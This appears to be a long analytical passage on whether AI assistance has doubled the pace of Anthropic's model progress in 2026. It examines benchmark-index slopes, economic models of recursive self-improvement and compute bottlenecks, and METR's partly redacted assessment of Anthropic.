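The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good test of the unit because one of the boldest claims can be checked against later data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Anthropic had fitted two straight lines to its index, one before a chosen model and one after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, so two months at the new pace equal 8.6 months at the old one.

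The article also estimated from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the old rate, that 8-point gain would take only six months. The fitted slope implies a larger gain, about 11 points in two months, probably because the fitted lines don't pass exactly through Opus 4.6. A later chart suggests a gain of 7 points. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which gives another estimate of the gain if Opus 4.6 was on the trend.

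| Calculation | Progress in two months |
|---|---|
| Ratio of fitted slopes, 4.28 × 2 months | 8.6 months |
| 5.8 points above trend at 13.6 a year, plus the two months | 7.1 months |
| Gain of 8 points at 15.7 a year | 6.1 months |
| Gain of 7 points at 15.7 a year | 5.4 months |

Mythos Preview clearly scored higher than the old trend predicted, but "eight months" of progress is at the top of the range, and the figure of "two" months is even less certain. When Anthropic put the break in the trend one model earlier, at Claude Opus 4.5, the new slope was 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the old one. About four and a half months passed between that model and Mythos Preview, so this calculation gives roughly eight months of progress in four and a half, which is less than half the pace of eight months in two.

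Release dates are an unreliable way to measure pace over such short periods. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, a gain of 8 points would have implied a pace 1.5 times the old one instead of 3 times. The article suggests that the company may have announced the model unusually early because, with no public release planned, it needed less time for testing and safeguards.

The two models also probably differ in size. According to leaks discussed in the article, Mythos belongs to a new class of models larger than the Opus series. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, was only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. A comparison between Opus models would therefore have shown almost no acceleration at that time. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI, though it kept the details secret.

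The article treats the jump as a probable outlier. Data from the following six months support this. METR's trend for the year to October 2026 rises about 29 points a year, almost exactly the slope Anthropic found with the earlier break. At 67.4 points a year, the index would have risen another 34 points between April and October, compared with about 15 at METR's rate. dprkay found that a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fits the data quite well. In that case, part of the "extra" progress was a one-time gain that doesn't indicate the pace in later months.

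### When a common scale is enough

A defender of the unit can reply that it doesn't require an absolute scale of ability, because it only compares a company's progress with earlier progress on the same scale. The size of an ECI point is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because doubling every score would double both the yearly gain and the baseline rate.

The reply is fully convincing when both periods cover the same range of ability. Suppose the leading companies took two years to improve from 140 to 155, and a follower later did it in one. On any scale that ranks the models correctly, the follower made two years of the leaders' progress in one year. Kimi K3's lag behind the leaders is likewise the same on any such scale.

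Claims about the frontier are different because no company has made the leader's progress from 155 to 170 before. Comparing that step with the one from 140 to 155 requires a scale on which the two are the same size.

The number of years of progress can depend heavily on whether gains are measured in hours or doublings. Suppose a model's time horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in one year and from 8 hours to 512 in the next. The horizon doubles three times in the first year and six times in the second, so the second year counts as two years of progress at the first year's pace. Measured in hours, the horizon grows by 7 in the first year and 504 in the second, so the second year counts as 72 years of progress. Doublings are the better choice here because horizons followed a fairly steady exponential trend for years, while the yearly gain in hours was never stable enough to serve as a baseline.

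For the acceleration of 2024, the ECI gives about 1.9 years of progress per year and the time horizon about 2.1. The agreement between these separately constructed measures can make the claim about the frontier more credible, although both rely heavily on programming tasks. On WeirdML, where Epoch AI found no speed-up, each year since 2024 is worth about one earlier year. Quoting only "two years in one" therefore leaves out the kind of work in which AI progressed that fast.

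## How faster research shortens calendar time

If AI is causing part of the recent speed-up, the pace could keep rising. AI lets researchers get more done each day, so they find algorithmic improvements sooner. Those improvements make the next model more capable, which speeds up their work further. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

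When researchers work faster, overall progress can speed up by a much smaller factor. Researchers who work ten times as fast may find better algorithms only three times as fast, which may only double the overall pace. This could weaken the effect that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

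### Why doubling the pace may take a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra starts from a doubled pace and works back to the speed-up of researchers that would explain it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Suppose they normally supply a share s of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. To double the total, they must supply 1 + s instead, so

required speed-up of algorithmic progress = (1 + s)/s = 1 + 1/s

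Shares (s) of two thirds and one half give Cotra's figures of 2.5 and 3 times. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The formula then becomes 1 + 0.8/s, which gives 2.2 to 2.6 times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

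research input = √(labour × experiment compute)

Economists call this kind of formula a Cobb-Douglas function. If researchers do nine times as much work with the same experiment compute, research input only triples. The labour uplift therefore has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or 4 to 9 times for Cotra's range.

The labour uplift needed to double the overall pace depends heavily on both assumptions. If labour has an exponent of a instead of 1/2, the required uplift is (1 + 1/s)^(1/a). The table shows values of this uplift.

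| Share of growth from algorithms | Required speed-up of algorithms | Labour exponent 2/3 | Labour exponent 1/2 | Labour exponent 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2.5x | 4x | 6x | 16x |
| 50% | 3x | 5x | 9x | 27x |
| 41% | 3.4x | 6x | 12x | 41x |
| 21% | 5.8x | 14x | 33x | 190x |

The 41% comes from the earlier example of fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The 21% leaves out algorithmic gains that appear only as training runs grow.

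Some evidence supports the lowest exponent. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. But companies may not be able to hire as many excellent researchers as they would like. Labour's exponent would then be higher than its share of spending.

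With an exponent of 1/3 and a 41% share, the required uplift is close to the 40 times that Anthropic's earlier estimate implies, though Anthropic may not have used these assumptions. Redwood Research argued that if Anthropic bases decisions on such a conversion, it should publish its model or let outsiders review it.

Looking only at programming can also overstate the labour uplift. METR (2026) treats a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas combination of code and other work, with the share of time spent on code as the exponent on code. Suppose a researcher spends half the time on code, and AI makes coding ten times as fast without speeding up anything else. Output then rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. This assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every project needs the two in fixed proportions, output rises only by a factor of about 1.8, and it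 could not more than double even if coding took no time.

### Ideas get harder to find

A labour uplift that is large enough to double the pace today may not be enough in six months. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and each can be found only once. Faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. A common way to model this is

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research input and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. In it, research drives progress, but steady progress requires research input to keep growing.

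For efficiency A to grow at a constant rate, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, where R is research input. Each doubling of research input then brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. Researchers can estimate this ratio, called the return to research, by dividing the growth in log efficiency by the growth in log research input.

The model gives a surprisingly modest answer for a one-off speed-up. Suppose that research input has been growing 2.5x a year, which is close to recent growth in staff and chips at AI companies. Then AI triples it once, and it goes on growing at the old rate. With λ = 1, algorithmic progress is three times as fast at first, but it gradually returns to its old pace as ideas get harder to find. In the long run, algorithms are ahead of schedule by the time that research input would otherwise have taken to triple:

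ln 3/ln 2.5 ≈ 1.2 years

By Cotra's formula, a ninefold labour uplift triples research input. A permanent ninefold uplift would therefore make future algorithms arrive only about 14 months earlier.

Algorithms will keep improving twice as fast only if AI's uplift to research labour keeps growing. For that, research input must grow by a factor of 2.5², or 6.25, each year. Hiring and new chips still provide a factor of 2.5, so AI must provide another 2.5. Because research input grows with the square root of labour, the labour uplift must grow 6.25-fold a year, or 2.5-fold every six months. An uplift that starts at 4 must therefore reach 10 after six months.

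This matches the tenfold uplift that Cotra settles on, though it uses the low end of her range. If algorithms have to improve three times as fast, the necessary uplift is 9-fold at the start and 56-fold six months later. Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible, and notes that 10 is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff members report.

### When the loop sustains itself

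Companies can't increase their human workforce at these rates, but AI might supply the extra labour. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Research input is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). If the return λ/β is above 1, progress speeds up without any more chips or people. If it is below 1, progress slows down even though AI has fully automated research.

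The following example assumes λ = 1 and a first doubling of efficiency that takes six months.

| Return to research | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 12 months | 29 months |

Small differences in the return therefore lead to very different outcomes, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli gives their range for the return as 1 to 4.

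Most of these estimates come from years when compute was also growing. If half of the measured efficiency gain in language models depended on larger training runs, the return of 1.89 would fall to about 0.95, unless researchers with fixed compute found other improvements.

Even a return well above 1 doesn't determine how far the acceleration would go. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models its extent as depending on the return to research, the initial speed-up from automation, and the distance to the physical limits of efficiency. If algorithms are already close to those limits, they could improve very fast, but only for a short time.

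### Two conditions instead of one

Adding up all research labour in a single number implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and in October 2026 he proposed a model that separates how many research tasks AI can do from how cheaply it does them.

He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An AI that writes better code with the same compute therefore counts as more efficient, not more capable. The tasks are complements, so doing a lot of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another.

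Research output is limited by both the share of tasks AI can do and the compute available to run it. With the values in Tadepalli's main calculation, if AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited compute raises output at most 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the rest. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. But if there is only enough compute to do the work of nine AI researchers for every human one, output can't rise more than tenfold, however many tasks AI can do. Greater efficiency raises this limit because it in effect adds AI researchers, while greater capability spreads the same compute over more tasks.

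A self-sustaining acceleration requires both returns to be above 1. Tadepalli calculates a return of 1.07 for efficiency by dividing efficiency's logarithmic growth of 0.92 a year (about 2.5x) by the growth of AI companies' workforces, 0.86 a year. Each doubling of research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep the pace from falling.

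Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He then estimates how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, but he attributes only 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. The resulting return is 3.45.

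For the capability estimate, Tadepalli fits the distribution to METR tasks that took people more than four hours, only 15 of which have measured times. METR also chose these tasks to test AI systems, not to represent researchers' daily work. Including tasks of one to four hours would lower the return to about 1.4, which is still above 1 by a wider margin than the return for efficiency.

To combine the uncertainties, he ran 200,000 simulations, with each input drawn at random from a range based on published estimates.

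| | Capability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of the return | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| 95% interval | 0.60–8.22 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Simulations with a return above 1 | 85% | 56% |

The capability and efficiency returns were both above 1 in 49% of the simulations, and in those cases progress accelerates without limit. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence and on data from past AI development.

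Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated without limit, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. The wide disagreement between estimates of algorithmic progress is therefore the main reason nobody can say whether the loop would sustain itself. In the model, reducing the return to efficiency by about 6% from its central estimate would be enough to prevent an explosion, no matter how fast capability grows, which suggests a target for governments that want to prevent one.

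Tadepalli's model has important omissions, which bias its result in different directions. It includes compute for running AI researchers, but not for training models or carrying out experiments. If it counted experiment compute as a research input, total research input would have grown by about 1.15 a year on a logarithmic scale instead of 0.86, and the efficiency return would fall to 0.8. The model also leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any person, and it can't describe full automation because it always leaves some tasks to people.

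### Experiment compute

Thinking faster doesn't make a training experiment finish sooner. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If labour and experiment compute start out equally important and only labour increases, research input rises as follows:

| Labour uplift | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Elasticity 2 |
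|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 2.0x | 10x | 30x |
| 1,000x | 2.0x | 32x | 270x |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research input can at most double. Algorithmic progress would then never reach the factor of 2.5 that Cotra's calculation requires, however capable AI became.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, it is probably a good substitute for labour. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that halving the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use six times as much compute per employee.

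Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, dividing research compute by the compute used to train the best current models, because experiments may need to be nearly as large as those models. Although each operation became cheaper, models grew so quickly that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

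Neither result is strong evidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The researchers also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of possible full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. An estimate from Epoch AI, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, puts research at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs at 10%. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticities, but a ratio that changed over time would.

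The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can often learn about large models from small ones. If they can predict results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. AI could help them choose better experiments, stop failures early and extrapolate more accurately. Better algorithms also let an experiment reach the same performance with less compute. But these savings don't help if companies use them to build more capable models and then have to test ideas at the new scale. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments.

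If AI really has doubled Anthropic's recent pace of progress without faster growth in compute, then either labour and experiments did not start out equally important or the elasticity between them is above 0.5. A bottleneck could still appear later. METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, according to The Indian Express, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

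### Unautomated work, training runs and hardware

The research that AI can't do may also determine the pace. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI helps researchers make one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole process becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, because the other part hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while AI improves one part, then stalls on the rest. Progress also has to stall on parts with little room to improve, such as chip utilisation.

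However, the remaining human work may shrink quickly. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This is some evidence that AI is improving at research judgement as well as coding, though these decisions may be easier to compare than the choice of what to work on for the next year.

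Training time also limits how quickly a company can produce new models. If every new model requires a three-month run and each run has to finish before the next begins, a company can produce at most four generations a year. Besides diminishing returns, Eth and Davidson see two main obstacles to a runaway loop, training time and the cost of experiments, but they argue that workarounds could still allow one. A company could use a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency to train an equally capable model in 30 days instead of 90, but it couldn't also use that gain to make the model more capable. Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by improving an existing model through further training or better software around it.

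Hardware responds more slowly still, since new chip factories take years to build. More capable AI can bring in money for more chips, which creates a slower economic loop around the research loop. Public opposition can interrupt this economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. All of these obstacles are compatible with a large temporary speed-up. They are stronger arguments against the research loop continuing for years on fixed hardware than against it producing several years of progress in a single year.

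### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 how much each gain in capability would have to speed up research for the loop to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies the strengths of the links in the loop:

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency and research input have each grown by an estimated factor of about three a year, which implies a return to research of about 1. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one natural-log unit) is worth roughly 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point must raise research input by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

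To estimate the actual gain, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported for Mythos Preview. That works out at

ln 4/16 ≈ 0.09, or 9% per point

which is below the threshold. It is also probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their uplift, and labour is only one part of research input. With Cotra's exponent of 1/2, 9% more labour per point gives only about 4% more research input.

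A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. AI could double Anthropic's pace while the company keeps hiring people and buying chips, but progress would slow again if those inputs stopped growing. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, much as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. So they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

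The latest staff reports don't show such a rise. The reported uplift tripled from about 4 times to 12 times between April and October 2026. If Anthropic's index rose at METR's rate of 29 points a year, the uplift grew by about 8% per point. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic's index differs from the public one and the staff answered informal polls.

The uncertainty in the threshold is larger than the difference between 9% and 8%. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho has suggested, and research input still grows threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The reported gains would already meet that threshold, at least before correcting for exaggeration or for labour's limited share. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year instead, the threshold is about 18%. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends, like Tadepalli's,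 on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress.

They also take METR's NanoGPT experiment, where the agents' gains soon levelled off, as a reason to expect the loop to weaken. Cunningham has compared this to picking apples. AI quickly takes those within reach, and more pickers of the same height don't help. A more capable model can reach higher, so the result is better evidence about the value of running extra copies of current models than about the value of better ones.

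Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve every kind of ability. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and computers can often check that work automatically. Cunningham and colleagues think that rapid progress would therefore appear first in software, mathematics and games. AI could make several years' progress in those areas in a few months, while progress in messier work stayed slow for lack of suitable training data.

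## Whether the pace has doubled since 2025: evidence from inside AI companies

Outsiders can test only the models that AI companies release, and the companies seldom publish how they made them. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, draws on data from inside the company. METR worked with Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October.

thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it saw. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for internal models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute figures for many areas, headcount, spending on AI agents over time, counts of lines of code, and staff surveys. METR also read internal documents about research that AI had done on its own, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Some sensitive topics were off limits in the interviews, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR would have found relevant.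 METR takes no payment for this kind of work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies do give it access to their models and free usage, which it needs for its research.

The assessment contains a measurement of how fast Anthropic's scores on its benchmark index (AECI) grew and a broader judgement based on everything METR saw. People summarise both as "twice as fast", but the evidence for each is different.

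### The slope of the benchmark index

METR estimated that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, the new one is about 29, with an interval of about 22 to 42. METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, different benchmarks and certain models left out. Almost every version gave a result of around two, according to 80,000 Hours. The result therefore doesn't depend on one odd model or test, but these checks can't detect a problem shared by all the versions, such as unequal steps on the index.

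The case that the pace has doubled depends largely on three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August–September and September–October. From public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then kept rising at the old rate.

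The table shows why the later models matter so much. It lists how many points the index would have gained since October 2025 if the old trend was 15 points a year. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 6 points above the old trend.

| | By April 2026 | By July 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 7.5 | 11 | 15 |
| Jump of 6 points in April, then the old trend | 13.5 | 17 | 21 |
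| Slope rises to 29 points a year in October 2025 | 14.5 | 22 | 29 |

A one-time jump and a steeper slope predict almost the same score in April, but by October their predictions differ by 8 points, which is more than half a year of progress at the old rate. thezvi had thought a jump was a valid but unlikely reading of the public models, and now thinks the unreleased models rule it out.

They don't rule out a mixture of the two. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for this, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A similar fit by dprkay, which included a jump at Mythos Preview, gave 1.63. In the example above, progress at 1.4 times the old rate would add 21 points over the year, and a one-off jump would add the other 8 of the 29.

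On Ord's reading, Anthropic still made two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in the year to October 2026, but the following year would bring 21 points instead of 29 if the slope stayed the same. Ramez Naam had drawn this distinction in September, before METR's assessment, arguing that AI had raised the level of capability but not its rate of growth. The unreleased models are evidence against the strict version of his view for Anthropic's benchmark scores, but they don't show how much of the year's gain was a change in level.

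Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main part of its evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may well be true, but the argument then depends on evidence that Ord and other outsiders can't examine.

### METR's broader judgement

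METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is slightly wider at both ends than the index's statistical interval, as expected, since the interval covers only error in the slope, while METR's judgement also has to allow for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. Reuters quoted a narrower range of 1.5 to 2.5, but thezvi's extracts and a German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, both give 1.3 to 3.

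Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team, and the translation attributes the conclusion to most of the METR staff who worked on the project. They had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Ideas get harder to find, and much of past progress depended on growing compute, so a large acceleration would probably need some other input to grow remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong. These shifts are some evidence that the researchers didn't simply find what they were looking for, though Greenblatt's is weaker evidence because he was mostly reacting to METR's judgement.

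METR says its estimate of a doubling could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks that computers can check, or to the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or if benchmark scores understate the growth in real-world effects.

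### Why METR rules out compute and credits AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute did grow, but compute growing at a constant rate adds the same amount to logarithmic progress each year, so it can speed up progress only by growing faster than before. In the earlier example, where compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, doubling total logarithmic growth through compute alone would require compute to grow 75-fold a year. METR had Anthropic's compute figures and would almost certainly have noticed growth close to that.

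This does not fully answer Ord. A company's total compute can follow a smooth trend while the share used for one model changes abruptly. If Anthropic gave Mythos a much larger share than it gave its earlier models, the index would jump even if total compute had not accelerated. METR may have checked for this, since it had data on compute in each area of training, but those data are not public.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the increase in pace rather than the pace itself. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace, of which AI accounts for 0.72 and other causes for 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing 1.18 times as fast as it used to, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress is instead 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, the ends of METR's range, the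 same calculation gives factors of about 1.2 and 2.1.

80,000 Hours describes the part of the reasoning that Anthropic left in. METR considered a hiring spree, a large new data source, and a research breakthrough, any of which could have started the acceleration, but it did not think they could explain why the acceleration lasted a year. Researchers in several areas said AI had sped up their work a lot. One described finding very promising directions because people can try ten ideas with Claude and see which work. The timing also fits, since the slope changed in about October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

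METR says that other causes probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, which weakens the argument from timing. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, puts the speed-up of research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. Both figures are far below the labour uplift of 4 to 9 times that Cotra calculates is needed to double the pace.

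So something other than AI must have steepened the slope at first, and AI must have become the main cause later. If the slope stayed the same, the other causes faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if, for instance, a research breakthrough stopped producing gains just as the new models became useful, but it would be quite a coincidence. Alternatively, the pace rose during 2026, and the rise doesn't show when a single straight line is fitted to the whole period. METR's remark that some growth rates may have increased recently fits the second explanation. With so few models in a year, benchmark scores are probably not enough to show which explanation is right.

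### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR remained free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. METR also included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss.

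Readers can therefore see the benchmark slope, but they can't check how quickly algorithmic efficiency improved in each stage of training, how compute grew, or how METR arrived at 80%. They also can't check METR's finding that no serious bottleneck is likely within 12 months. METR has little confidence in that finding because its understanding changed several times during the work. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

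Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled everything. According to the German translation, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is convincing for training methods but less so for summary figures, such as the yearly growth in total training compute, from which a rival could probably learn little about how to copy Anthropic.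 thezvi would like Congress to subpoena the full report, an idea he credits to Kelsey Piper.

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

### Anthropic's position on its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. The company has said that by the time it reaches this threshold, it will have made its models harder to steal and will be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Several estimates of the speed-up followed within three months.

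| Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2x |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures | 1.97x |
| System card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5x |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9x (1.5–2.8x) |

The August statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but no measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish the two. If the interval around 1.97 is similar to the one METR later gave for the index, the data were about as consistent with a speed-up above 2 as with one below it. The public report gave little indication of this. METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, and published its review on the same day as its assessment. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration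 that was occurring", as KSL reports.

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae. If the newest models depart most from the old trend, an estimate based on public models will always lag behind the company's real position. This is a strong reason for a safety rule to count internal models.

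Anthropic has since changed its answer. 80,000 Hours reports that in the latest filing for its stock-market listing, the company says it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications but does not say in the filing what it will do. McCandlish had promised a separate report "in the coming weeks" with the company's analysis of its pace, its position under the policy, and new steps on safety and security.

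Anthropic and METR now agree that the threshold has probably been reached or very nearly reached, but their evidence is not independent. Both work from Anthropic's data, and two of the company's specialists in measuring acceleration worked closely with METR throughout.

### One company and one kind of task

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors, or that its earlier models may have been less tuned to the tests than theirs. If it was catching up, part of the gain came from matching abilities others had already shown were possible, and its pace should fall back once it leads. Less tuning would mean that the earlier models' scores understated their abilities, and that some of the later gain may have come from better preparation for the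 tests.

The best models released by summer 2026 lie close to Epoch AI's existing trend line for reasoning models, so there is no sign of a doubling that year at the public frontier. But the public index leaves out unreleased models, which were decisive at Anthropic, so it can't rule out a similar acceleration inside other companies. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

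All the benchmark evidence also comes from tasks with answers that are easy to grade. Nobody knows whether progress on messier work has sped up as much, and Naam's figures for OpenAI's internal tasks, where the 80% horizon hardly moved between March and October, suggest that some of it hasn't. Easily graded tests can also understate progress, because a fixed set of problems can't measure ability beyond its hardest question. METR notes that gains in AI's mathematics scores have not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

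### How much staff say AI helps them

Anthropic's employees report an effect much larger than a doubling. In October, users of the most capable internal model reported an average 12-fold gain in productivity, compared with 6-fold for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier and 4-fold for Mythos Preview in April. In a LessWrong thread, wunan quotes a still earlier system card in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2-fold and a mean of over 3-fold. The person whose comments wunan quotes suspected that even those figures were inflated.

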